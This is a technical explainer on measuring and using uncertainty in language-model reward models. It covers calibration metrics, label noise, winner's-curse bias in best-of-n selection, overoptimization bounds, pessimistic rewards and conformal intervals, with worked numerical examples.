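A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement as text, often after some reasoning. Its uncertainty can come from its own output, with no extra head or ensemble. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, generate M short responses to the same input with varied sampling settings and compute

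consensus = (number of responses that give the most common answer) / M.

If consensus is at least 0.8, the system returns the common answer. Otherwise it generates several longer chains of reasoning, and a small separate model picks the best one. About 58% of the benchmark inputs met the threshold. The estimate requires M short generations for each input and is rough when M is small. With ten responses, an input on which the model gives the same answer 80% of the time would miss the threshold about a third of the time.

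Judges that give numerical ratings allow a similar measure. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored answers with two Claude models by averaging ten sampled ratings. They used only the average, but the spread of the ten ratings would show how consistent the judge was.

Responses may differ because the question has no clear answer (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model hasn't learned enough to answer it (epistemic uncertainty). Low consensus doesn't distinguish between these causes, since all the responses come from the same weights. If the model has a strong but mistaken preference, for instance for confident-sounding answers, it will give the same wrong judgment every time and consensus will be 1, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

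## How calibration is measured

Researchers test uncertainty estimates on labelled pairs that the reward model did not train on. They measure calibration and also discrimination, which is how well the uncertainty separates the comparisons the reward model gets wrong from those it gets right.

### Expected calibration error

For each pair of answers, a reward model predicts which one people prefer and with what probability. That probability, which is always at least 0.5, is its confidence in the comparison. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group comparisons with similar confidence into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. Here are ten invented comparisons in three bins:

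| Bin | Confidence and result | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.98 right, 0.96 right, 0.94 wrong, 0.92 right | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.78 right, 0.75 right, 0.72 wrong | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.58 right, 0.55 right, 0.52 wrong | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

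ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

ECE = 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.14

The model is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the bottom one. Because ECE uses absolute values, these errors add up instead of cancelling.

### Counting each pair in both orders

Preference datasets usually mark one answer as preferred and the other as rejected. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, point out that if researchers take the probability of the preferred answer as the prediction, the preferred answer always wins, so the observed frequency is 100% in every bin. On the ten comparisons above, this mistake gives an ECE of 0.37 instead of 0.14, and the ECE can reach zero only if every preferred answer gets a probability of 1.

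LeVine and colleagues avoid this problem by using the larger of the two probabilities, as in the table. Shen and colleagues instead count each pair twice, once in each order. The top comparison then contributes a prediction of 0.98 for the winning answer and 0.02 for the losing one. ECE is still 0.14, but the predictions now range from 0 to 1.

A reliability diagram plots the average prediction in each bin against the share of those answers that won. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The ten comparisons, counted in both orders, give six points:

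| Average prediction | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that won | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The right half of such a diagram always mirrors the left half. As *RewardUQ* explains, overconfidence therefore appears as a curve that is too flat, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Without both orders, half of the diagram is missing, as in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026). Zhou and Biyik trained its reward models for simulated robots on data that always put the preferred item second.

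### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people preferred, then

Brier score = average of (1 − p)²

log loss = average of −log p.

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. For the ten comparisons, the Brier score is 0.217 and the log loss is 0.664. A model that gave every answer a 50% chance of being preferred would get 0.25 and 0.693. Reversing the order of the answers changes neither measure. Log loss is the Bradley-Terry training loss computed on test pairs, and it has no upper limit. A wrong comparison at 99.99% confidence adds 9.2 to the log loss sum but at most 1 to the Brier sum.

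Both are proper scoring rules, which means that the true probability has the best expected score. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. The expected scores for three possible predictions are:

| Predicted probability for A | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

Both exaggerating and hedging make the expected score worse, so a model gains nothing by reporting anything but its honest estimate.

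*Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on reward models that score individual reasoning steps, notes that expected calibration error (ECE) falls to zero if a model predicts the average success rate for every input. The Brier score usually stays above zero even when a model is perfectly calibrated, because the outcomes are uncertain. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends proper scoring rules for judging probabilities and treats ECE as a development tool that reflects only one aspect of performance.

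Shen and colleagues showed that a reward model's ECE can improve when its training labels get worse. When they reversed 30% of the training labels in UltraFeedback, the resulting model's ECE on RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because the noise pushed its predictions towards 0.5 and so reduced its overconfidence. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell only slightly, to between 93% and 95% of its peak across four base models.

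The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. On one simulated walking task, Zhou and Biyik found that their own method had the lowest ECE of the five methods tested, but an ensemble had a lower Brier score.

### Whether uncertainty ranks the errors

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for error detection measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong comparison has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every wrong comparison is more uncertain than every right one, and uninformative uncertainty gives 0.5. The ten comparisons above include three wrong and seven right ones, which form 21 wrong-right pairs. The wrong comparison has the lower confidence in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 0.67.

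Papers also use AUROC for a different task. LeVine and colleagues use it to measure how well a score separates translated text from the English originals. A score could separate them perfectly without identifying which comparisons are wrong.

Retained accuracy is the accuracy on the pairs that remain after dropping the most uncertain ones. The model in the example is right on 70% of all ten pairs, 71% after dropping the three most uncertain, and 75% after dropping the six most uncertain. Dropping pairs at random would leave the accuracy at 70% on average. The gain is small because one of the errors has a confidence of 0.94.

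AUROC and retained accuracy use only the order of the uncertainties, so they work for quantities that are not probabilities, such as the standard deviation of an ensemble's reward differences. For the same reason, they cannot detect that all the uncertainties are ten times too small.

Three hypothetical reward models show how calibration and discrimination differ. Each is right on 65% of a very large set of pairs. The constant model assigns 65% confidence to every comparison. The varied model assigns 75% confidence to half of the comparisons and 55% to the rest, and is right on exactly 75% of the first half and 55% of the second. The overconfident model makes the same errors as the varied model but assigns confidences of 99% and 95% instead of 75% and 55%.

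| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.228 | 0.647 | 0.50 | 65% |
| Varied | 0 | 0.218 | 0.625 | 0.61 | 75% |
| Overconfident | 0.32 | 0.326 | 1.268 | 0.61 | 75% |

ECE is the same for the constant and varied models, even though the constant model cannot separate good comparisons from bad. AUROC and retained accuracy are the same for the varied and overconfident models. The Brier score and log loss differ across all three models, but a bad score on either one alone doesn't show whether the cause is poor calibration or poor discrimination.

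Splitting the Brier score into two parts solves this problem:

Brier score = average of (confidence − accuracy)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Accuracy here is measured among comparisons with the same confidence. The overconfident model's score of 0.326 consists of 0.109 from miscalibration and 0.218 from the uncertainty that would remain after perfect recalibration. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) recommends reporting the share of the score that recalibration would remove, which is 33% here, because the value of expected calibration error (ECE) has no clear interpretation.

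A common way to recalibrate is temperature scaling, which divides every reward difference by a constant chosen on held-out data. With a constant of 2, a difference of 2.2 becomes 1.1, and the confidence falls from 90% to 75%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this method surprisingly effective for neural network classifiers. Temperature scaling leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so it cannot improve AUROC or retained accuracy. The constant may also be wrong for data unlike the held-out set.

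### More than two answers

Best-of-n sampling picks one answer from many, so it depends on the probability that an answer is the best of the whole set. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, prove that a model can be calibrated on pairs without being calibrated on the top choice, and vice versa. In one of their examples, three answers are equally good and a model correctly gives every pair a probability of one half, but it gives one answer a one-in-six chance of being the best when the true chance is one in three. A Bradley-Terry reward model could not make this particular error, because equal pairwise probabilities imply equal rewards.

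Thies and colleagues also computed ECE for the top choice on RewardBench 2, where reward models pick the best of four answers. Models with lower ECE tended to be more accurate. The association was weakest for maths and for the Precise IF category, which tests whether answers meet exact, checkable instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip makes an answer in these categories completely wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less closely. ECE from general chat data may therefore be a poor guide to how a reward model handles instruction following.

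### RewardUQ's measures for intervals

The measures above test a single probability. *RewardUQ* adds measures for its reward intervals and for the bounds they imply on the preference probability.

The bound calibration error groups comparisons by their upper bound and counts only violations:

bound calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × max(observed frequency_b − average upper bound_b, 0).

If the average upper bound in a bin is 0.80 and the answers win 86% of the time, the gap is 0.06. If they win 60% of the time, the gap is zero because the win rate is below the bound. Lower bounds need no separate measure, because the lower bound for A over B is one minus the upper bound for B over A, and the data include each pair in both orders.

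An interval that runs from 0 to 1 never has a bound error, but it is useless. *RewardUQ* therefore also measures how often the intervals support a decision. It calls a comparison confident if the reward intervals of the two answers do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs for which the comparison is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share for which it is confident and wrong.

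The ranking score combines the two:

ranking score = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT).

T and F are the numbers of right and wrong comparisons, CT and CF are the numbers of each that are confident, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the score is the share of right comparisons that are confident minus the share of wrong ones that are. *RewardUQ* likens this version to Youden's index, a statistic for rating diagnostic tests. It resembles AUROC but uses one cut-off instead of all of them. With α = 1, the score is the confident-true rate minus the confident-false rate, which favours accurate models. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2.

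That choice matters. Suppose a reward model is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and consider three sets of intervals around its rewards:

| Intervals | CT | CF | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.2 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 40 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Zero width | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Very wide | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.2, the moderate intervals score barely higher than no uncertainty estimate. A more accurate model that was right on 90 pairs would score 0.62 with zero-width intervals. A high ranking score can therefore come mostly from accuracy, so it needs to be reported with the confident-true and confident-false rates. The score also depends on the interval multiplier β, which *RewardUQ* set to 2 for two of its methods and to 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. AUROC computed from the uncertainty of the reward difference would not change with β.

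*RewardUQ* also guards against badly sized intervals when tuning its methods. It first limits ECE to 0.05 and the bound calibration error to 0.01, then ranks the settings by the ranking score.

### What binary labels cannot reveal

An epistemic interval should contain the true reward, but preference data record only which of two responses was preferred. With one label per pair, researchers can estimate a frequency only by pooling many different pairs, and errors on some pairs can cancel errors on others.

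Suppose a reward model gives a large group of pairs a preference probability of 0.69, with bounds of 0.67 and 0.71, but the true probability is 0.50 for half of the pairs and 0.88 for the other half. The preferred answer wins 69% of the time overall, so both ECE and the bound calibration error are zero, even though the interval does not contain the true probability for any of the pairs.

Collecting many labels for each pair would expose this error, because the share of people who prefer A estimates the preference probability for that pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability determines the difference between the two rewards, but not either reward by itself. Experiments with a gold reward, a trusted standard that researchers can query directly, avoid this limit.

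### Bins, sample size and label noise

ECE depends on the number of bins. If the ten comparisons in the opening example all go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.77, the accuracy is 0.70 and ECE drops from 0.14 to 0.07, because over- and underconfidence partly cancel. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) explains that wide bins hide errors, but narrow bins contain too few examples to measure a frequency well. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found relative differences in ECE of up to about 13% between using 10 and 20 bins for GPT-5.2 on a knowledge test. The model's stated confidence clustered on a few values, so small changes to the bin boundaries moved many answers between bins.

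Small samples inflate ECE, because chance makes the observed frequency in each bin differ from the prediction. Take a perfectly calibrated reward model whose confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Its expected ECE is about:

| Pairs | Bins between 0.5 and 1 | Expected ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.016 |

Counting each pair in both orders doesn't help because it adds no new judgements. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) showed the same effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier. With 200 examples and 15 bins, its ECE was consistently well above zero.

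Chance inflates ECE more on difficult test sets. The observed frequency varies by chance more than twice as much in a bin with 55% accuracy as in an equally large bin with 95% accuracy. A reward model that is less accurate on unfamiliar data can therefore have a higher ECE there even if it is just as well calibrated. A fair comparison between familiar and unfamiliar data requires large samples or an estimate of the ECE that chance alone would produce on each.

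One remedy, recommended by Roelofs and colleagues, is to use bins with equal numbers of examples and to increase the number of bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence from bin to bin. In ten tests, their measure picked the best recalibration method seven times, and standard ECE did so three times. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses their measure for language models. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias of a closely related measure becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, suggest making the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many pairs would justify twice as many bins. *V-ECE* (2026) fits the relation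 between predictions and outcomes on one part of the data and measures the error on another, so that a poor fit can only lower the estimate. A simpler precaution is to check whether a finding holds under several measures, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) does with variants of ECE, log loss and the Brier score.

Label noise is harder to deal with because more data do not remove it. If labellers mark the wrong answer at a rate of ε, whichever answer is better, then

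observed frequency = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true frequency.

With a label error rate of ε = 0.1, a true frequency of 0.90 appears as 0.82. A model that correctly predicts 0.90 therefore looks overconfident by 0.08. A model that has learned to predict 0.82 from equally noisy labels looks calibrated, but would look underconfident on a benchmark with carefully checked labels. Hanada and Futami show that averaging several labels or taking a majority vote does not generally remove this bias. They instead estimate each labeller's error rates from examples that several people labelled, then invert the formula that relates true frequencies to observed ones.

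Their correction assumes that each example has one true label. That is reasonable for a maths answer, but not for two jokes on which people really disagree. There, the reward model should predict the split in the labels, and correcting for it would make a well-calibrated model look underconfident.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) merges noisy ratings into three coarser labels (bad, normal and good) before computing ECE, and reports 5.2% for its best model on RewardBench. This ECE is for ratings of single answers, so it is not comparable with an ECE for comparisons between pairs of answers.

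### Choosing a measure for each use

Developers who filter data drop the comparisons that the reward model is least sure about. If they drop a fixed share, such as 30%, they need to know the model's accuracy on the comparisons that remain, and calibration doesn't matter. If they instead drop every comparison below 60% confidence, calibration matters too, because an overconfident model would leave too many doubtful comparisons in the data.

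Best-of-n with an uncertainty penalty compares answers to the same prompt, and none of the measures above directly tests how well the uncertainties help with that comparison. An AUROC computed over all pairs can be high because the model is less certain on hard prompts than on easy ones, which does not help it choose between answers to one prompt. A more relevant test is whether, among answers to the same prompt, the most overestimated rewards are also the most uncertain. This requires a gold reward or many ratings per answer. The sizes of the uncertainties also matter, but only relative to one another.

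Routing sends uncertain comparisons to a slower but better judge. With a fixed budget for the judge, retained accuracy measures how reliable the remaining comparisons are. Without a fixed budget, the developer has to weigh the expected gain against the cost, which requires calibrated probabilities. If the judge is right 90% of the time and the reward model has a 60% chance of being right on a comparison, sending it to the judge raises the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points. If the reward model's estimate were wrongly 95%, the comparison would not be sent.

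Error-detection AUROC can understate the value of epistemic uncertainty for routing because it counts every wrong comparison as an error to detect, including those where people are evenly divided and a better judge can't settle the question. The number of errors the judge corrects among the comparisons it receives is therefore a more useful measure for routing.

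## What theory says about uncertainty under shift and selection

Calibration metrics average over many answers or comparisons, but the answer best-of-n returns is more likely than an ordinary one to be scored too high. A simple model gives the size of this effect.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the true quality q of a language model's answers to a prompt has a standard normal distribution. The reward model's score is s = q + e, where the error e is also standard normal and independent of q. On ordinary answers, the reward model's errors average zero, and the interval from s − 1.645 to s + 1.645 contains the true quality 90% of the time.

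The variances of q and e add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages √2 × 1.77 = 2.50.

The score s is the sum of quality and error, which have the same distribution, so by symmetry each has an expected value of s/2 for any given s. Best-of-n uses only the scores to choose, so the same holds for the winner. Its true quality and its error therefore each average 1.25.

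| n | 1 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average winning score | 0 | 2.50 | 3.55 | 4.58 |
| Average true quality of the winner | 0 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| How often the 90% interval contains the true quality | 90% | 69% | 44% | 19% |

The gap is half of the winning score. Yu and colleagues use the standard result that the expected maximum of n standard normal draws is at most √(2 log n) and approaches that value as n increases. The gap therefore grows with n without limit, but slowly.

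*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a more general formula. If the errors have variance V, and true quality accounts for a share λ of the variance of the scores, the winning score is too high by

√(V(1 − λ)) × m_n,

where m_n is the average of the highest of n standard normal draws. In the example V = 1 and λ = 0.5, which gives 1.25 again. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) identifies this as the optimizer's curse, a term from decision analysis, and shows that a threshold has a similar effect even without competing candidates. Suppose a change to a system makes it worse by 1, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, and the developer accepts the change only if it measures as an improvement. Whenever the developer accepts it, the measurement is too high by 1.53 on average. Keeping every training example that scores above some cut-off has the same kind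 of bias.

Dividing every score by 2 would remove the overestimate in the normal example. The reward model would then be calibrated at every score, so answers scored 1.25 would have an average true quality of 1.25. But best-of-n would still return the same answers, because dividing doesn't change their order. The right divisor also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If the developer switches to a language model whose answers have a quality variance of 0.25, average true quality is only a fifth of the original score, and s/2 is too high again.

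Average measures of agreement also offer little protection against loss from selection with real reward models. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) analysed 14 scorers that each chose among 32 answers, on five benchmarks with checkable answers, including IFEval. It calculated how large the loss from selection could be, given a scorer's agreement with correctness on statistics such as correlation. For nearly every statistic the limit stayed at 1, the largest possible loss, and the single exception lowered it to 0.992.

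On 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and benchmark, the scorer did worse than a rule that always returned the answer in one fixed position, such as the seventh. This is weaker evidence against the scorers than it seems, because the rule used the position that was best in hindsight. With 500 questions and half of the answers correct, the best of 32 positions would beat a random pick by 4 or 5 percentage points through luck alone.

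### Which uncertainty can help best-of-n

Since an equal penalty on all of a prompt's candidates changes no choice, only differences in uncertainty within the prompt can help best-of-n.

Those differences matter because selection favours uncertain scores. *Decision System Engineering* considers ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them, one of whom knows its value exactly. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 contests. The same arithmetic applies to ten equally good answers if the reward model scores one perfectly and makes independent, symmetric errors on the rest.

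Suppose true quality is again standard normal, but the error variance v differs between answers. The expected quality of an answer is then

s / (1 + v).

Expected quality here is the score divided by 1 + v, where v is the error variance. An answer with a score of 3 and an error variance of 2 has an expected quality of 1.0. An answer with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 1.6, so it is the better choice. Subtracting k standard deviations from each score, as a pessimistic rule does, also ranks the second answer higher if k is above 1.1. The two rules differ for scores below the average, where dividing by 1 + v moves an uncertain score up towards zero and subtracting a penalty moves it further down. This difference is usually harmless in best-of-n, which seldom returns such answers.

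Ensembles estimate v from disagreement, which doesn't include errors that the members share. Split the error of each member into a part common to all members and a part of its own, each with variance 0.5. Averaging more members reduces only the members' own errors:

| Ensemble | Winning score, n = 16 | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Five members | 2.23 | 1.40 |
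| Unlimited members | 2.16 | 1.44 |
| Perfect reward model | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Even with unlimited members, the winning score is too high by 0.72. The standard deviation between members is about 0.71 for every answer, whether their shared error is large or small, so subtracting the standard deviation would not change which answer wins. The ensemble helps here only by averaging. A shared error does harm only when it favours one kind of answer to a prompt over another, such as the long, unhelpful replies that every member of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble scored highly.

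### How more samples can lower quality

In the normal model, true quality rises with n, but only half as fast as the score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) shows how true quality can instead fall as n grows. The paper assumes only that the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² over the answers the language model ordinarily writes to a prompt.

The mean squared error can be small even when the reward model makes large errors on rare answers. If the language model writes some answer 1% of the time, the reward model can be wrong by 10ε on that answer and add only 0.01 × 100ε² = ε² to the mean squared error.

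How much this matters depends on coverage, which measures how readily the language model already writes the answers that a developer wants. Let π(y) be the probability that the language model writes answer y, and π*(y) its probability under a better model that the developer would like to match. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as

C = average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers drawn from π*.

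If the better model always gives one answer, and the language model writes that answer once in 50 tries, the coefficient C is 50. A high coefficient means poor coverage. For coefficients of 16 or more, they prove that no method of choosing among the samples can guarantee a loss in true reward below ¼√C × ε. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.25.

Best-of-n has a further problem. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the n draws, so it makes any answer at most n times as likely as before. Call the increase for each answer its ratio. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

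average error on returned answers ≤ √(average of ratio²) × √(average of error²) ≤ √n × ε,

where both averages on the right are over ordinary answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, the loss compared with π* is at most

C log(1/ε) / n + √n × ε.

As n grows, the sample is more likely to include a good answer, which lowers the left-hand term. It is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates, which raises the right-hand term.

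Huang and colleagues prove that losses of order √n × ε really occur, using an example with three possible answers. Here is one version, with ε = 0.1:

| Answer | How often the language model writes it | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 50% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is nearly right on 99.5% of what the language model writes. But best-of-n returns the bad answer whenever it appears among the samples:

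| n | 1 | 8 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Average true reward | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

This is a simple case of overoptimization. The proof uses a different example for each n, in which the bad answer has probability 1/(2n). It shows that for every n there is a prompt on which best-of-n does badly, which is weaker than showing that answers to every prompt eventually get worse as n grows.

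A developer could try to stop at the best n, which is of order (C/ε)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. For a fixed C, the loss is then of order ε^(2/3), while the unavoidable loss is of order ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001. The best n also differs between prompts, and the developer usually knows neither C nor ε.

### Limiting how far selection can go

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't require the reward model to output an uncertainty. It limits how much more likely any answer can become. The method looks for the distribution of answers p that maximises

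average score − γ × ½ × average of (p(y)/π(y) − 1)²,

where the average in the penalty is over ordinary answers and the developer sets γ. The penalty is a χ² divergence, which rises steeply when p makes an answer many times more likely than before. The solution is

p(y) = π(y) × max(0, (score − λ)/γ),

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the three-answer example with γ = 0.1, λ is 0.70. The good answer becomes 1.97 times as likely as before, and the bad one 2.97 times as likely. The system would return the good answer 98.5% of the time and the bad one 1.5%, and drawing more samples would not change these rates.

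In practice, the system estimates λ from n sampled answers. It then goes through them in turn, accepts each with probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/γ), and returns the first it accepts. If γ is about ε/√C, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of order √C × ε, which matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant. For a fixed γ, their guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n, so quality may still fall from an early peak, but not below the guaranteed level.

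The guarantee requires more samples, of order √C/ε. Ignoring constants, logarithms and C, that is 1,000 samples when ε = 0.001, compared with 100 for best-of-n at its best setting. The developer also has to choose γ without knowing C or ε. Replacing the χ² divergence with the more familiar KL divergence would require far more samples. At γ = 0.1, the number could be of order e^10, or about 22,000, instead of about 10.

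The experiments used maths and chemistry questions, four reward models and 8,192 samples per question. With the smallest reward model and Phi-3-Mini as the language model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on grade-school maths by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model and Mistral-7B, best-of-n raised accuracy by 64% and InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 53%.

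Limiting selection therefore improved results where the reward model was poor and worsened them where it was good. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues used the best γ for each case but kept best-of-n at 8,192 samples. They note that, according to their theory, best-of-n with a well-chosen n should already be near-optimal on questions with right and wrong answers.

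### Pessimism as protection against a worst case

Another line of theory starts from a reward model that does report its uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, suppose that it gives each answer a distribution p of possible rewards, and derive a single number to use in its place. They imagine an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution Q but pays for moving away from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

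effective reward = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)].

A large β makes moving expensive and so limits the adversary.

To solve this, let M = E[exp(−r/β)], the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and define a distribution that shifts weight towards low rewards:

Q*(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/β) / M.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log p(r) − β log Q*(r) − β log M. Substituting this for r in the expression to be minimised cancels the terms in log p and leaves

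β × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log M.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so the adversary's best choice is Q = Q*. The effective reward is therefore

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

Several familiar rules are special cases. As β grows without limit, the effective reward approaches the mean of the ensemble. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest member's score. If the possible rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly

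μ − σ²/(2β).

This gives a reason to subtract a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation, and a value for the multiplier. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model in reinforcement learning, but they note that the two have different roles.

The normal formula can go badly wrong when the scores have two peaks. Take an ensemble in which eight members score an answer 2 and two members score it −3. The mean is 1 and the variance, dividing by K − 1, is 40/9 = 4.44. At β = 1, the exact formula gives

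−log(0.8 × e^(−2) + 0.2 × e^3) = −log 4.13 = −1.42,

and the normal formula gives 1 − 4.44/2 = −1.22.

| β | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effective reward | 0.78 | −1.42 | −2.20 | −2.84 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | 0.78 | −1.22 | −3.44 | −21.22 |

At β = 0.5, the normal formula gives a value lower than any member's score. Ranking answers by this formula could then select an answer that all ten members score at −3.2, even though every member scores the original answer higher. Hahami and colleagues suggest adding higher-order terms when the distribution is lopsided, but in this example, adding the next term at β = 1 would move the estimate to about −3.2, further from the exact value.

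They still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small. Neither formula is reliable with few ensemble members. With five normally distributed scores, the relative error in the estimated variance alone is about 71%.

The argument for pessimism depends on treating the uncertainty as adversarial. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, β log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian view of reinforcement learning, which raises the reward of uncertain answers. For the ensemble above, it gives 1.78 at β = 1. If the distribution p were exactly right, choosing the answer with the highest mean reward would maximize expected quality without a penalty. Subtracting a penalty makes sense mainly as protection against errors in p, which are likely on inputs that differ from the training data.

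But the formula can only protect against possibilities that p includes. If all ten members wrongly score an answer at 2, the effective reward is 2 for every β. The formula also counts an arbitrary offset in one member's scores as uncertainty, because it uses the scores without adjusting them. Hahami and colleagues explain what existing rules assume, but they ran no experiments to show which rule works best. Yu and colleagues prove a benefit of pessimism only in a simplified setting with linear rewards and normally distributed answers.

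### What conformal intervals guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds even if the reward model is inaccurate. It needs a calibration set of answers that have trusted ratings and that the model did not train on. In the simplest version, the developer computes the reward model's absolute error on each of 99 calibration answers and finds the 90th smallest. If that error is 0.7, the interval for a new answer runs from its score minus 0.7 to its score plus 0.7.

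Such an interval is guaranteed to contain the true rating at least 90% of the time if the calibration answers and the new answer are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new answer's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the reward model is poor, but the intervals will be wide.

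The 90% is an average over all answers. If a fifth of the answers are hard, intervals could contain the rating for 99% of easy answers and 54% of hard ones and still meet it.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use intervals that vary in width. Their reward model predicts quantiles of the rating, which divide the scale into bands of equal probability. For each calibration answer, they find the smallest number of bands at which the shortest block of neighbouring bands includes the actual rating. They then choose the number that covers the required share of calibration answers. A new answer's interval is its shortest block of that many bands, and the interval's width is the uncertainty estimate.

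Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual answer, not only on average, as the calibration set grows. The proof needs further assumptions, including that the predicted quantiles become accurate and that ratings have a single peak. A single peak is needed because the proofs require each shorter block to lie inside the longer ones. If some people rate an answer 1 and others 5, the shortest block can jump from one peak to the other as it grows.

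Both main uses of a reward model break exchangeability, because reinforcement learning changes the source of the answers and best-of-n selects them by score. In the normal example above, conformal calibration on a large set of ordinary answers would give an interval close to s ± 1.645, and the table shows how quickly its coverage falls among the answers best-of-n selects.

Pan and colleagues designed their intervals for reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. In one of their examples, the group's mean reward is 9. A padded answer with a reward of 20 gets an advantage of 1.66, and a good, concise answer with a reward of 8 gets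 −0.15.

Their remedy is to convert each interval width into a noise variance and calculate the advantage as

(reward − group mean) / √(signal variance) × signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the signal variance is the group's variance minus its average noise variance. Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three answers have 1. The padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40. But the concise answer's goes from −0.15 to about −0.22, because the formula divides by the square root of the signal variance, which is smaller than the group's standard deviation. Training would still discourage the good answer, since the group mean includes the inflated reward in full.

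The conversion also makes the noise variance four times too large, because it divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 instead of the 3.29 that a normal distribution requires. The interval is for a person's rating, so its width includes disagreement between raters as well as uncertainty about the reward.

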